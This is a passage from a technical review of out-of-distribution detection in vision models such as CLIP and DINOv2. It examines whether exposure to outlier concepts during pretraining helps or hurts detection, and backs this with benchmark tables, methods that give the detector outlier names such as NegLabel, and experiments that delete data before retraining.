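Nearest neighbours still do well on the sharp datasets, which give a more reliable test. With Caltech-101 as ID, the nearest-neighbour score raised MoCo v2 from 85.4% to 96.4% and the supervised ResNet-50 from 97.5% to 97.9%. All seven encoders were between 96% and 99%, so the pretraining method mattered little. With Food-101, all seven exceeded 99.7%, although household objects are easy outliers for a set of dishes. The self-supervised features therefore contain enough information to reject these familiar outliers, but the linear probe with MSP uses it poorly.

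Other scores on the same probes similarly show that how much familiar outliers hurt a self-supervised encoder depends heavily on the score, though the ID images are again from CIFAR-10. ODIN, which slightly alters each image before computing a softmax score, raised SwAV from 81.1% to 98.0% and MoCo v2 from 69.4% to 87.0%. The energy score lowered MoCo v2 to 62.2%.

Fine-tuning the whole network also shrank the gap from 26 points to 4, with MoCo v2 rising to 93.0% and the supervised ResNet-50 to 97.1%. Miyai and colleagues think that fine-tuning erases what the encoder learned about the outliers in pretraining. But if the supervised encoder's success depended on that information, losing it should have made the encoder worse. A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning adapts the features to the ID classes, which helps both encoders.

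### What the study can say about CLIP

Miyai and colleagues then applied the same probe and score to CLIP. The next table compares the AUROC of CLIP's encoders with that of supervised encoders of the same type.

| ID set | Encoder | Pretraining | ImageNet outliers | iNaturalist | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K labels | 95.77% | 87.31% | 89.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | OpenAI's CLIP | 61.06% | 68.65% | 65.92% |
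| Caltech-101 | ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K labels | 97.52% | 91.57% | 93.22% |
| Caltech-101 | ResNet-50 | OpenAI's CLIP | 86.37% | 73.23% | 80.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K labels | 93.42% | 84.78% | 81.91% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's CLIP | 68.04% | 71.66% | 61.09% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/16 | CLIP on LAION-2B | 73.54% | 80.06% | 73.05% |

CLIP does far worse in every comparison, including those with sharp Caltech-101 photographs. Miyai and colleagues conclude that CLIP is vulnerable to familiar outliers. They count all of these outlier sets as familiar because they assume that CLIP's 400 million training images include most kinds of natural photograph. That is a reasonable guess, but they did not measure the exposure. They also list no unfamiliar outliers for CLIP, so its probe may do equally badly on those.

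The low figures may partly reflect the use of MSP as the score, which is also a weak choice for CLIP probes on ImageNet-1K. Switching to nearest neighbours raised the CLIP ResNet-50 from 61.1% to 98.9% with CIFAR-10 as ID, and from 86.4% to 90.4% with Caltech-101. The Caltech-101 gain is more trustworthy, since blur may have helped with CIFAR-10. Even with that gain, CLIP remains about six points below the ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s on the same outliers.

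Two other results count against the idea that more exposure makes outliers harder for CLIP. The encoder trained on LAION-2B beat OpenAI's on every outlier set in the table, although it trained on over five times as many image-text pairs. Adaloglou and colleagues also used a linear probe with MSP on the largest CLIP model and measured an AUROC of 98.7% with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as outliers. CIFAR-100 consists of common animals and objects, which must appear very often in LAION-2B. That encoder is much larger, so exposure could still hurt smaller models, but the result shows that a CLIP probe can reject common concepts well.

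### Exposure with labels

Encoders pretrained on ImageNet-21K allow a test of familiarity's effect on full-resolution images. Their pretraining classes include many of the outlier classes used with ImageNet-1K and all of those in ImageNet-O, and they may have trained on the ImageNet-O images themselves.

Adaloglou and colleagues tested three such encoders with a linear probe and the energy score, then tested publicly available versions fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. The table gives AUROC, with the largest CLIP model for comparison.

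| Encoder | NINCO, probe | NINCO, fine-tuned | ImageNet-O, probe | ImageNet-O, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNext-B, ImageNet-21K | 95.4% | 88.8% | 94.9% | 85.8% |
| ViT-L, ImageNet-21K | 95.2% | 91.3% | 95.3% | 92.1% |
| ResNet-50 and ViT-B hybrid, ImageNet-21K | 95.9% | 92.9% | 95.8% | 92.1% |
| CLIP ViT-G, LAION-2B | 90.4% | not reported | 92.9% | not reported |

All three probes beat CLIP on both outlier sets, and all three encoders do worse after fine-tuning. One would expect both results if labelled pretraining gave the outlier classes their own clusters and fine-tuning on the ID classes then blurred them.

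The energy score could also cause the loss, because it often works poorly on fine-tuned networks. On NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues measured an AUROC of 85.8% with energy on a fine-tuned ConvNext-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The same network reached 92.5% with ViM, which combines the logits with unusual directions in the features. A fine-tuned vision transformer reached 95.0% with Mahalanobis distance. Fine-tuned networks can therefore retain much of the useful information even when energy does not capture it.

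Fine-tuning can also worsen outlier detection in encoders that did not learn the outliers' labels. Adaloglou and colleagues found that CLIP's ViT-H had an AUROC of 89.8% on NINCO with a probe and the energy score, but 83.9% after fine-tuning, with MSP as the score instead. DINOv2, which was trained without labels or captions, also got worse on three of four outlier sets when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned it on ImageNet-1K.

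Extra training images can hurt OOD detection when they have the wrong labels. In the noisy student method, a teacher network labels a large pool of other images with ID classes and a student network learns from them, so some outliers in the pool can receive ID labels. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested an EfficientNet-B7 trained this way on a pool of 300 million images. With relative Mahalanobis distance, its FPR95 on NINCO was 68.7%, compared with 54.6% for the version trained only on ImageNet-1K, although it classified ImageNet more accurately. With MSP, the noisy-student network was slightly better, so the harm again depends on the score.

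### Outlier classes inside and outside ImageNet-21K

NINCO allows a more specific test. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked its 64 classes with the help of an ImageNet-21K classifier and found that 55 overlap with the ImageNet-21K classes used in pretraining. If pretraining helped because the model had learned the outlier classes, it should help much more with those 55 than with the other nine.

They tested seven networks trained on ImageNet-1K, each with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining. The table gives the average reduction in FPR95 with pretraining, in percentage points, calculated from their results.

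| Score | 55 classes in ImageNet-21K | 9 classes not in ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 13.9 | 7.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 13.5 | 21.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 13.3 | 13.9 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 14.1 | 17.0 |

With MSP, pretraining helps about twice as much on the classes it covered as on those it didn't, but with the other three scores it helps at least as much on the classes it didn't cover. Bitterwolf and colleagues likewise saw no substantial difference between the two groups, though they advise caution because nine classes is a small group and the groups differ in difficulty.

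The same split helps test a suggestion from the comparison of CLIP training sets, that fine-tuning on ImageNet-12K might improve detection by teaching CLIP some of the outlier classes. ImageNet-12K is a subset of the full ImageNet collection, so it cannot have taught the nine missing classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested CLIP-pretrained transformers with and without this fine-tuning, using a score based on cosine similarity to the ID class averages. For the model that started from OpenAI's CLIP, fine-tuning lowered FPR95 from 53.4% to 34.1% on the nine missing classes and from 54.4% to 39.9% on the other 55. Training on a wider range of labelled classes thus seems to improve the features in general, beyond any benefit from learning particular outliers.

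Zero-shot CLIP also does better on the nine classes. The base model's FPR95 was 62.8% on them and 82.6% on the other 55. The names of the 55 classes were probably among OpenAI's search queries, so CLIP's pretraining data probably covered them well. If exposure by name made outliers easy to reject, CLIP should do well on these 55. With MSP, the 12 networks trained only on ImageNet-1K did slightly worse on the nine classes than on the rest, so the nine are not easier for every model. But a class missing from ImageNet-21K can still be common on the web, so this is only a rough test of CLIP's exposure.

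### Exposure without labels or captions in DINOv2

DINOv2's exposure was unusual because its developers chose most of its training images for their similarity to ImageNet and other existing datasets. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) reports that the developers used a self-supervised network trained on the full ImageNet collection to turn the curated "seed" images and the web images into vectors. They then retrieved the web images with a high cosine similarity to the seeds.

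About 100 million of DINOv2's 142 million images were included because they resemble ImageNet images, according to *Evaluating General Purpose Vision Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2023). The seed images for this search included ImageNet-21K, which covers most of NINCO's classes and all of ImageNet-O's. The pipeline therefore searched for images resembling many of the standard outliers, though without their class names.

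*Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) uses a simpler version of the recipe. It starts from about two billion web images and ends with 161 million, of which five sixths were retrieved by similarity and the rest are mostly ImageNet. Training on such a set exposes even an encoder trained without captions to many ImageNet-like outliers.

DINOv2 nevertheless rejects common outliers well with nearest neighbours, so heavy exposure without labels doesn't necessarily hurt detection. This agrees with the Caltech-101 results, where nearest neighbours worked well on self-supervised encoders. DINOv2's performance doesn't show that exposure helped, because the same data selection also supplied many pictures resembling the ID classes.

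Oquab and colleagues did not use two of the outlier sets, iNaturalist and Places, as seeds for selecting images. Even so, training on the images they selected gave better classification on both than training on the full ImageNet collection. The selected set was ten times as large and more varied, so the gain need not come from greater similarity to those two datasets.

DINOv2 is a poor control for CLIP's exposure because both models were probably trained on images of the outlier concepts and differ in how they learned from them. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) describes DINOv2's data as closely aligned with standard vision tests. It instead trains text-free encoders on less curated web images from MetaCLIP, a dataset built for CLIP-style training. Comparing CLIP with those encoders on the same outlier tests would remove much of the difference in image selection.

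### Industrial images that CLIP has rarely met

The opposite case is a task whose images rarely appear on the web. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) presents photographs of more than 3.1 million small objects falling through an industrial sorting machine. The objects belong to 444 classes, mostly foods such as nuts, seeds and grains, and each appears against a plain blue background.

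One of their tasks uses seven kinds of almond product as the ID classes. CLIP's base model classified only 20.34% of the ID images correctly, compared with about 14% for random guessing. Adjusting the prompts and class descriptions raised this to 34.70%. A small ResNet-18 trained on the almond images reached 95.5%.

CLIP's detection was worse than guessing. Krumpl and colleagues measured the following AUROC values for MCM.

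| Outliers | MCM on CLIP |
|---|---|
| Other foods | 43.7% |
| Non-food objects, such as glass and stones | 37.5% |
| Photographs from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places and Textures | 22.9% |
| Synthetic images, such as noise and plain colours | 9.6% |

Specialized detectors did far better. GRAM, a score based on correlations between a network's activations, reached 91.4% on the other foods with a small network trained only on almonds. A CLIP-based method that learned from 16 in-distribution images reached 73.7%.

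An AUROC below 50% means that outliers usually score higher than ID images. The MCM formula may explain how this happens. The score is the largest of $K$ probabilities, so it is at least $1/K$, or about 0.143 for seven classes. If CLIP can hardly tell the seven almond names apart for an almond image, the image scores close to this minimum. An ordinary photograph may match one of the names slightly better than the others by chance, which is enough to give it a higher score.

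Krumpl and colleagues take the results as evidence that CLIP fails on specialized data outside its training distribution. That is fair for the task as a whole, but the results don't show that unfamiliar outliers are harder for CLIP to reject. The ID classes are unfamiliar too, and CLIP's failure to recognise them is enough to make MCM fail, as it was with satellite photographs. The detector failed to reject even the most familiar outliers, ordinary web photographs. A test of exposure to the outliers would need ID classes that CLIP recognises well, and would vary only how familiar the outliers are.

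In another experiment from the same paper, Krumpl and colleagues trained a small ConvNext network on the same almond task twice, once from scratch and once starting from ImageNet weights. The AUROC values were as follows.

| Outliers | MSP, from scratch | MSP, ImageNet weights | Nearest neighbours, from scratch | Nearest neighbours, ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other foods | 73.1% | 87.7% | 83.8% | 90.6% |
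| Non-food objects | 74.6% | 89.4% | 88.3% | 92.9% |
| Web photographs | 57.5% | 93.9% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Synthetic images | 61.1% | 93.9% | 89.1% | 96.4% |

With MSP, pretraining helped most on the web photographs, which include ImageNet images. Krumpl and colleagues warn that this overlap with the pretraining data may inflate the results. But the gain on synthetic images was almost as large (33 points, compared with 36 for the web photographs), although ImageNet has no classes for noise or plain colour. With nearest neighbours, pretraining improved results on the web photographs by 5.7 points, about the same as on the other outliers. The almond task has only about 9,400 training images, so ImageNet pretraining probably helped mainly by giving the network better general features.

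## What changes when the detector is given names for the outliers

A detector whose listed classes are dog breeds can reject a photograph of a wolf in two ways. It can find that the photograph fits none of the breeds well, as MCM does, or it can use a second list that includes "wolf" and find that this name fits better than any breed. The first method could work even if the model had never seen a wolf, but the second requires the model to connect pictures of wolves with the word "wolf", so it explicitly relies on what the model learned about the outliers.

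### From supplied names to a dictionary

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gave CLIP the names of the outlier classes. They computed a softmax over the ID and outlier names together and scored each image by the total probability of the ID names. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as outliers, AUROC rose from 69.5% without the outlier names to 94.7% with them. The names may have added less than 25 points, because the 69.5% baseline was low. Ding and Pang (2024), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Label Exposure*, measured 83.1% for MCM on the same pair with a slightly different base model.

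Esmaeilpour and colleagues objected that users rarely know what the outliers will be. Their detector, ZOC, generates candidate names from the test image. They trained a text generator to write captions from CLIP's image features, and ZOC keeps the 35 most likely words at each position. Across five benchmarks of small images, ZOC averaged an AUROC of 91.0%, compared with 87.3% for CLIP with MSP. But ZOC also generates words for ID images. For one photograph from the ID class "espresso", it produced "coffee", which took probability away from the correct name.

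This problem grows with the number of ID classes. In *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) rebuilt ZOC with newer language models for ImageNet-1K. Its average FPR95 was 85.2%, about twice MCM's 43.9%.

Their own method, NegLabel, takes the outlier names from a dictionary. It starts with the nouns and adjectives in WordNet and compares each with all the ID names in CLIP's text space. It keeps the 10,000 words that are least similar to the ID names, ignoring each word's closest 5% of ID names so that a few unusual classes don't decide the matter. Write $s_k$ for an image's cosine similarity to ID name $k$ and $n_m$ for its similarity to outlier name $m$. The score is

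$$S_{\text{NegLabel}} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k/\tau}+\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{n_m/\tau}},$$

with a temperature $\tau$ of 0.01. In the earlier example with three ID classes, the outlier had similarities of 0.24, 0.21 and 0.20 to the ID names. Without outlier names, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal and every image scores 1. Adding one outlier name with a similarity of 0.31 changes the outlier's score to

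$$\frac{e^{24}+e^{21}+e^{20}}{e^{24}+e^{21}+e^{20}+e^{31}} \approx 0.001.$$

The ID image in that example had similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20. If its similarity to the new name is also 0.20, its score stays above 0.9999. MCM at the same temperature gave the OOD image 0.936 and the ID image 0.9999, a far smaller gap. NegLabel also adds up the probabilities of the ID names, so a terrier image that matches two listed breeds almost equally well doesn't get a lower score for it.

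But a long list of outlier names can also lower an ID image's score. If the ID image had a similarity of 0.20 to each of 10,000 outlier names, its score would fall to 0.69. Jiang and colleagues therefore divide the names into 100 groups of 100, score the image against each group and average the results. The ID image then scores 0.995.

On the base CLIP model, NegLabel lowered the average FPR95 on iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures from MCM's 43.9% to 25.4%, below the 29.3% that Zhao and colleagues reported for DINOv2 with nearest neighbours. On iNaturalist alone, FPR95 fell from 32.2% to 1.9%. But much of the average gain depends on the prompt. Jiang and colleagues used "The nice {label}." With the usual prompt, "A photo of a {label}.", the average was 36.8%. They compared the prompts on the same four outlier sets, so the 25.4% is probably a little optimistic.

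They also tried the true names of the outlier classes, as Fort and colleagues had done, and the average FPR95 fell to 14.7%. On iNaturalist, the true names gave an FPR95 of 1.5%, barely better than the dictionary.

### The true names on *Fi-ImageNet-1k*

Rozumnyi and colleagues ran the most informative version of this experiment, using the 655 mislabelled ImageNet images in their benchmark. They gave eight image-text models three kinds of outlier names and scored them with the NegLabel formula:

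- 5,000 dictionary words, chosen by NegLabel's method
- about 19,600 names from a language model, which they had asked for 20 things easily confused with each ID class
- the 522 true names of the outliers

The table gives FPR95. The column for ID names alone shows each model's best result from seven scores.

| Model | ID names only | Dictionary | Language model | True names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
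| CLIP-B/16 | 87.0% | 80.2% | 73.4% | 33.6% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 84.0% | 75.3% | 63.3% | 21.5% |
| AIMv2-L | 82.9% | 75.1% | 60.6% | 15.1% |
| MetaCLIP2-H/14 | 76.3% | 77.3% | 55.1% | 9.2% |
| PE-Core-L/14 | 76.2% | 74.8% | 55.5% | 8.2% |
| OpenCLIP-H/14 | 72.5% | 71.1% | 53.6% | 8.7% |
| SigLIP-SO400M | 71.8% | 74.0% | 55.6% | 7.8% |
| SigLIP2-g | 71.8% | 68.9% | 51.3% | 6.0% |
| Mean | 77.8% | 74.6% | 58.6% | 13.8% |

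The dictionary helps little because NegLabel picks words that are far from every ID class, while these outliers are very close to one of them. The language model's names are closer. With them, seven of the eight models beat the best supervised detector on this benchmark, which had an FPR95 of 64.4%. This is a practical advantage of language, since a user can add such names without collecting images.

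The true names reduce the mean by a further 45 points. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the models' features are good enough to solve the benchmark and that the choice of names limits detection. But the list of true names is also much shorter than the language model's. Each additional name can match some ID images, which lowers their scores and therefore the threshold. Adding the 522 true names to the other 19,600 would show how much of the gain comes from having the right names and how much from leaving out the wrong ones.

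The same models show a similar pattern on older outlier sets. The next table gives their mean FPR95. MCM is the score that uses only ID names. Rozumnyi and colleagues did not have true names for every image in iNaturalist and Places.

| Outlier set | MCM | Dictionary | Language model | True names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 41.8% | 1.2% | 40.4% | not available |
| Places | 58.7% | 47.7% | 73.4% | not available |
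| Textures | 55.3% | 66.4% | 72.4% | 7.5% |
| ImageNet-O | 60.8% | 57.6% | 53.4% | 19.0% |
| NINCO | 60.9% | 44.9% | 50.4% | 5.3% |
| SSB-hard | 78.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% | 22.9% |

Poorly chosen names can make detection worse than using no names, as on Textures. The language model's names barely help on iNaturalist, probably because ImageNet-1K has few plant classes, so the model generated few plant names.

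### What the names reveal about exposure

These models miss most of the outliers in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* until they are given the right names. The name "Denison barb", for instance, helps only if a model matches the picture of that fish to it better than to "electric ray". Arbitrary words don't have this effect, since adding 5,000 of them lowered the mean by only three points. The simplest explanation is that the models learned most of these concepts from captioned pictures.

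That is indirect evidence of exposure, because Rozumnyi and colleagues did not check what was in the pretraining data. Their benchmark is also biased towards things that are easy to name, because the annotators had to agree on a specific class for each image and relied partly on reverse image search. Objects that rarely appear on the web were therefore more likely to be excluded.

The experiment does not show that exposure helps MCM, which uses no outlier names. On the same images, MCM's mean FPR95 was 79.7%, so it accepted about 520 of the 655 outliers, compared with about 90 when the models were given the true names. MCM makes little use of whatever the models learned about Denison barbs. Exposure could still have lowered or raised MCM's error somewhat, but comparing the two scores can't show which, because the models' exposure is the same in both cases.

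Exposure thus explains the success of detectors that are given outlier names more convincingly than it explains MCM's. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their dictionary may contain the outliers' names. They consider this fair if the dictionary is large enough, just as they consider it fair to test a zero-shot model that may have seen relevant data in pretraining. That is a reasonable defence of NegLabel as a tool, but it does not make NegLabel's results evidence that CLIP can recognise novelty.

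### Could a name work for a concept the model never saw?

A name might help even if the pretraining data contained no example of the concept. One outlier in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* is a black-footed cat, which ImageNet had labelled a lynx. A model that had never seen this species might still match the picture to "black-footed" and "cat". Another outlier, the tayra, is a relative of the weasel, but its name gives no such clues.

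Related words can also substitute for an outlier's exact name. ZOC rejected a photograph of a boat even though "boat" was not among the words it had generated. Fort and colleagues used photographs of house numbers as outliers for CIFAR-100, and adding the single word "number" raised AUROC from 93.1% to 99.7%. Jiang and colleagues found that even 1,000 random WordNet words lowered the average FPR95 to 35.7%, although the list would miss most of the outliers' names.

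NegLabel's grouping also suggests this. Each name belongs to only one of the 100 groups, so it can lower an image's average score by at most 0.01. An image gets a low score only if it matches outlier names in many groups.

Jiang and colleagues explain how weak matches add up with a simplified model. Suppose an ID image matches any given outlier name with probability $p_1$ and an outlier image matches it with a higher probability $p_2$. Over $M$ independent names, the gap between the expected numbers of matches, measured in standard deviations of the outlier's count, is

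$$\frac{M(p_2-p_1)}{\sqrt{M\,p_2(1-p_2)}} = \sqrt{M}\,\frac{p_2-p_1}{\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}.$$

If $p_1$ is 1% and $p_2$ is 2%, the gap grows from 0.7 standard deviations with 100 names to 7 with 10,000. Real names overlap in meaning, so adding more eventually stops helping. NegLabel's FPR95 rose from 25.4% to 31.7% when Jiang and colleagues increased the list from 10,000 words to 50,000.

Ding and Pang tested related words more directly. They took a list of 11,508 nouns and removed any that overlapped with the class names in their test sets. They grouped the remaining nouns by meaning, kept the groups furthest from the ID names, and generated more reference points between those groups and the ID names. Adding these to CLIPN lowered its average FPR95 from 31.1% to 24.1%. Adding the raw list instead raised it to 35.6%.

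Exact names are therefore often unnecessary for far outliers. They seem to matter more for near ones, since the mean FPR95 on *Fi-ImageNet-1k* was still 58.6% with the language model's closely related names. But even the results with related words don't show that a name works for a concept CLIP hasn't seen, because removing "boat" from a list of names does not remove boats from CLIP's pretraining data.

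Researchers could partly check this without training a new model. OpenCLIP-H/14 learned from LAION-2B, whose captions are public, so they could count how often each of the 522 names appears in them. They could then compare how much common and rare names help, separating descriptive names like "black-footed cat" from opaque ones like "tayra". If opaque names that never appear in the captions helped as much as common ones, the model could hardly have learned them from captioned pictures.

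In a controlled test, researchers would train two models on the same data, except that in one model's training set, unrelated pairs would replace every image-text pair that shows or mentions tayras or other chosen concepts. They would then test both models on those concepts, with and without giving the detector the names. If the names helped both models equally, knowing parts and related words would be enough to get the benefit. If the names helped only the model that had seen the concepts, the benefit would depend on exposure. Scoring both models with MCM would also show whether exposure helps when the detector has no outlier names.

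## What happens when similar images are removed before training

The most direct test of exposure is to delete the relevant images from the pretraining data, retrain the model and see what changes. Audits, concept counts and comparisons of familiar with unfamiliar outliers can't show how the same model would have performed without those images.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M correctly classified about 35% of the test sketches that had no close match in its training data, and up to 69% of those with a near-copy there. The model may have learned from the matching images. The correlation may also arise because popular, typical drawings are both more common on the web and easier to recognise. To separate these explanations, the researchers deleted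 the similar images and retrained the model.

### Deleting the closest matches

They measured the similarity of two images by the cosine similarity of their vectors from a CLIP image encoder. For a test image $t$ and a training set $D$, the closest match has similarity

$$s(t,D) = \max_{x\in D}\cos(v_t,v_x).$$

For each test image, the researchers found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one. If ImageNet's closest match to a sketch of a dog had a similarity of 0.6, for example, they deleted every LAION image whose similarity to the sketch was above 0.6. The remaining LAION images were no more similar to any test image than its closest ImageNet match was.

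Mayilvahanan and colleagues started from LAION-200M, the 199.8 million pairs left after they removed redundant images from LAION-400M, and added ImageNet's training images with simple captions. They trained a new CLIP model (ViT-B/32) from scratch on each version of the data. The six test sets contain only ImageNet classes. They are the ordinary validation set, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A (photographs that are difficult for a ResNet-50 to classify), ImageNet-V2 (a newer set resembling the validation set) and ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions). The table gives classification accuracy in percent.

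| Training data | Pairs deleted | Validation | Sketch | R | A | V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | none | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 23.3 | 59.7 | 44.0 |
| Without close matches to Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 22.7 | 59.5 | 44.1 |
| Without close matches to R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 23.4 | 59.6 | 45.1 |
| Without close matches to all six sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 22.2 | 58.6 | 44.4 |
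| ImageNet only (ResNet-101) | not applicable | 77.2 | 27.6 | 39.8 | 4.5 | 65.6 | 36.6 |

Deleting the close matches to all six sets removed about 6% of the data. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points on Sketch, 5.0 on ImageNet-R and at most 1.2 on the other sets except ObjectNet, where it rose slightly, although the paper's text describes a fall on all six. The losses on Sketch and ImageNet-R were similar when the researchers repeated the experiment without adding ImageNet's images.

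Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that high similarity alone does not explain CLIP's ability to generalise. The table supports this conclusion, since the deletions removed only about 27% of CLIP's lead over the ResNet-101 on Sketch and 15% on ImageNet-R.

The table has no model trained after deleting 12.4 million random pairs, so it can't show how much of the loss came from having less data. That share was probably small, since going from LAION-400M to LAION-200M lowered scores by less than one point on every test set. The researchers did include a random control for much larger cuts, of 50 to 150 million pairs, and accuracy fell much faster when they deleted the most similar images first. But cuts of that size also remove many ordinary ImageNet-like images, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of close matches in particular.

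The cutoff also left many fairly similar images in place. After the deletions for Sketch, LAION still had 8.9 million images that came within 10% of the cutoff similarity, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet.

### Deleting a whole style

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a second experiment by some of the same researchers, removed an entire visual style. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Renditions are drawings, paintings and other images with flat or simplified textures. They used these labels to train and check classifiers that sorted the rest of LAION-200M, with thresholds set so that about 98% of the validation images accepted into either group were classified correctly. This gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.

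They then trained one CLIP model on the natural images and another on a random LAION sample of the same size. They also removed stray photographs from the rendition tests and stray renditions from the photograph tests. The table shows average accuracy on these cleaned tests.

| Training data, 57 million pairs | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
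| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs rose slightly. The natural set also lacked the ambiguous images, but that probably doesn't explain the drop, because putting renditions back reversed all of it (last row). The relative drop was similar for training sets of 4 to 57 million pairs.

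Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that CLIP does well on renditions largely because it was trained on renditions. They say this directly challenges the 2023 conclusion.

### Why the two deletions give different answers

The 2023 experiment removed images close to particular test images but left most of the renditions in the training data. When the researchers applied their new classifiers to the pruned data, they found that at least 6.4% of it was still renditions, compared with at least 7.9% before pruning. A model trained on it could learn what sketches look like from drawings of cats, learn what dogs look like from photographs, and combine the two to recognise a sketch of a dog. The 2024 model had almost no sketches to learn from. The results are therefore compatible, even though removing the closest matches lowered accuracy by a few points and removing almost all images in the style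 lowered it by more than half.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this kind of combination directly. They trained small CLIP models on captioned ImageNet photographs mixed with images from DomainNet, the collection of object classes in six styles. They tested each model on the same 15 classes in one style, with all 345 DomainNet class names as possible answers. Only the models in the last row of the table had trained on those 15 classes in the tested style.

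| Training data | Clipart | Painting | Sketch | Quickdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 20.3% | 34.1% | 19.5% | 0.8% |
| Photographs and the other styles | 27.4% | 33.8% | 30.1% | 4.8% |
| Photographs and the tested style, without the 15 classes | 17.1% | 31.4% | 19.2% | 2.0% |
| Photographs and all styles, without the 15 classes in the tested style | 27.6% | 34.6% | 28.1% | 1.7% |
| Photographs and all styles, with the 15 classes | 36.6% | 41.8% | 44.3% | 51.5% |

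Variety helped with clipart and sketches, even when the model had never seen the tested style. But accuracy stayed 9 to 16 points below that of a model that had seen the test classes in that style. On quickdraw, a collection of very simple doodles, combination failed almost completely. In the fourth row's setting, a model correctly classified about half of the doodles from classes it had seen as doodles, and under 2% of those from other classes.

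Supervised classifiers trained on the same mixtures also improved as the number of styles grew, so varied data helps even without captions. CLIP still performed better than these classifiers.

Training on sketches of the other 330 classes did not help the model recognise sketches of the 15 test classes. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut, which was to assume that every sketch shows a class it has already seen as sketches. When they instead used training sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers, accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%. Exposure to related images can therefore help or hurt, depending on which classes the images show.

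Kempf and colleagues suggest that the ability to combine known classes with known styles may explain why the 2023 deletions reduced performance so little, but they don't rule out other causes.

The same distinction applies to outliers such as the tayra, a weasel-like animal in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. Deleting only the web photographs closest to the test photographs would leave many other tayras in the training data. If detection then stayed the same, that would show it doesn't depend on near-copies, but the model would still have learned to recognize tayras from the remaining photographs.

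### From naming objects to rejecting them

These three studies measure whether a model can name known classes when the style changes, not whether it can reject new ones. Training on sketches of dogs helps a classifier by strengthening the match between a dog sketch and the word "dog". A detector that has to reject tayras benefits from training on them only if this weakens the match between a tayra and ID names such as "weasel", or moves tayra images away from weasel images. The accuracy lost after deletion therefore doesn't show how much AUROC would change, or whether it would rise or fall.

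*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. It excludes web-trained models to keep outliers out of the training data. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) removed a supposed outlier class from a document detector's fine-tuning and ID data, which raised its AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. This corrected a faulty test but did not measure pretraining exposure.

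### A deletion test with three-dimensional objects

No published study seems to have deleted outlier classes from CLIP's pretraining data and then measured detection. Rabino, Alliegro and colleagues (2023) ran the closest experiment in *OpenPatch*, using point clouds, which represent a three-dimensional object as a set of points on its surface. They pretrained a network to classify about 47,000 objects in 1,156 classes, then froze it. The detectors received synthetic models of the ID classes as references and had to separate real scans of those classes from scans of other objects.

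The researchers then repeated the pretraining without any class that matched or was related in meaning to a class in the detection task. They compared four scores. Nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis distance work much as they do for images. The extreme value machine (EVM) also fits a distribution to each ID class, but of a different kind from the one used for Mahalanobis distance. OpenPatch, their own method, matches small parts of an object to parts of the ID objects and gives a low score if the matches are distant or come from many different classes. The table gives averages over two choices of ID classes.

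| Score | AUROC, full pretraining | AUROC, classes deleted | FPR95, full pretraining | FPR95, classes deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 57.3% | 62.1% | 92.6% | 88.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 60.6% | 62.8% | 91.6% | 90.0% |
| EVM | 66.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% | 87.2% |
| OpenPatch | 72.0% | 67.1% | 81.4% | 84.5% |

After the deletion, two of the four AUROC scores improved and two got worse, and the mean fell slightly, from 64.0% to 63.2%. Rabino and colleagues attribute the losses mostly to the smaller pretraining set. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because they did not train a network after deleting an equal number of random objects.

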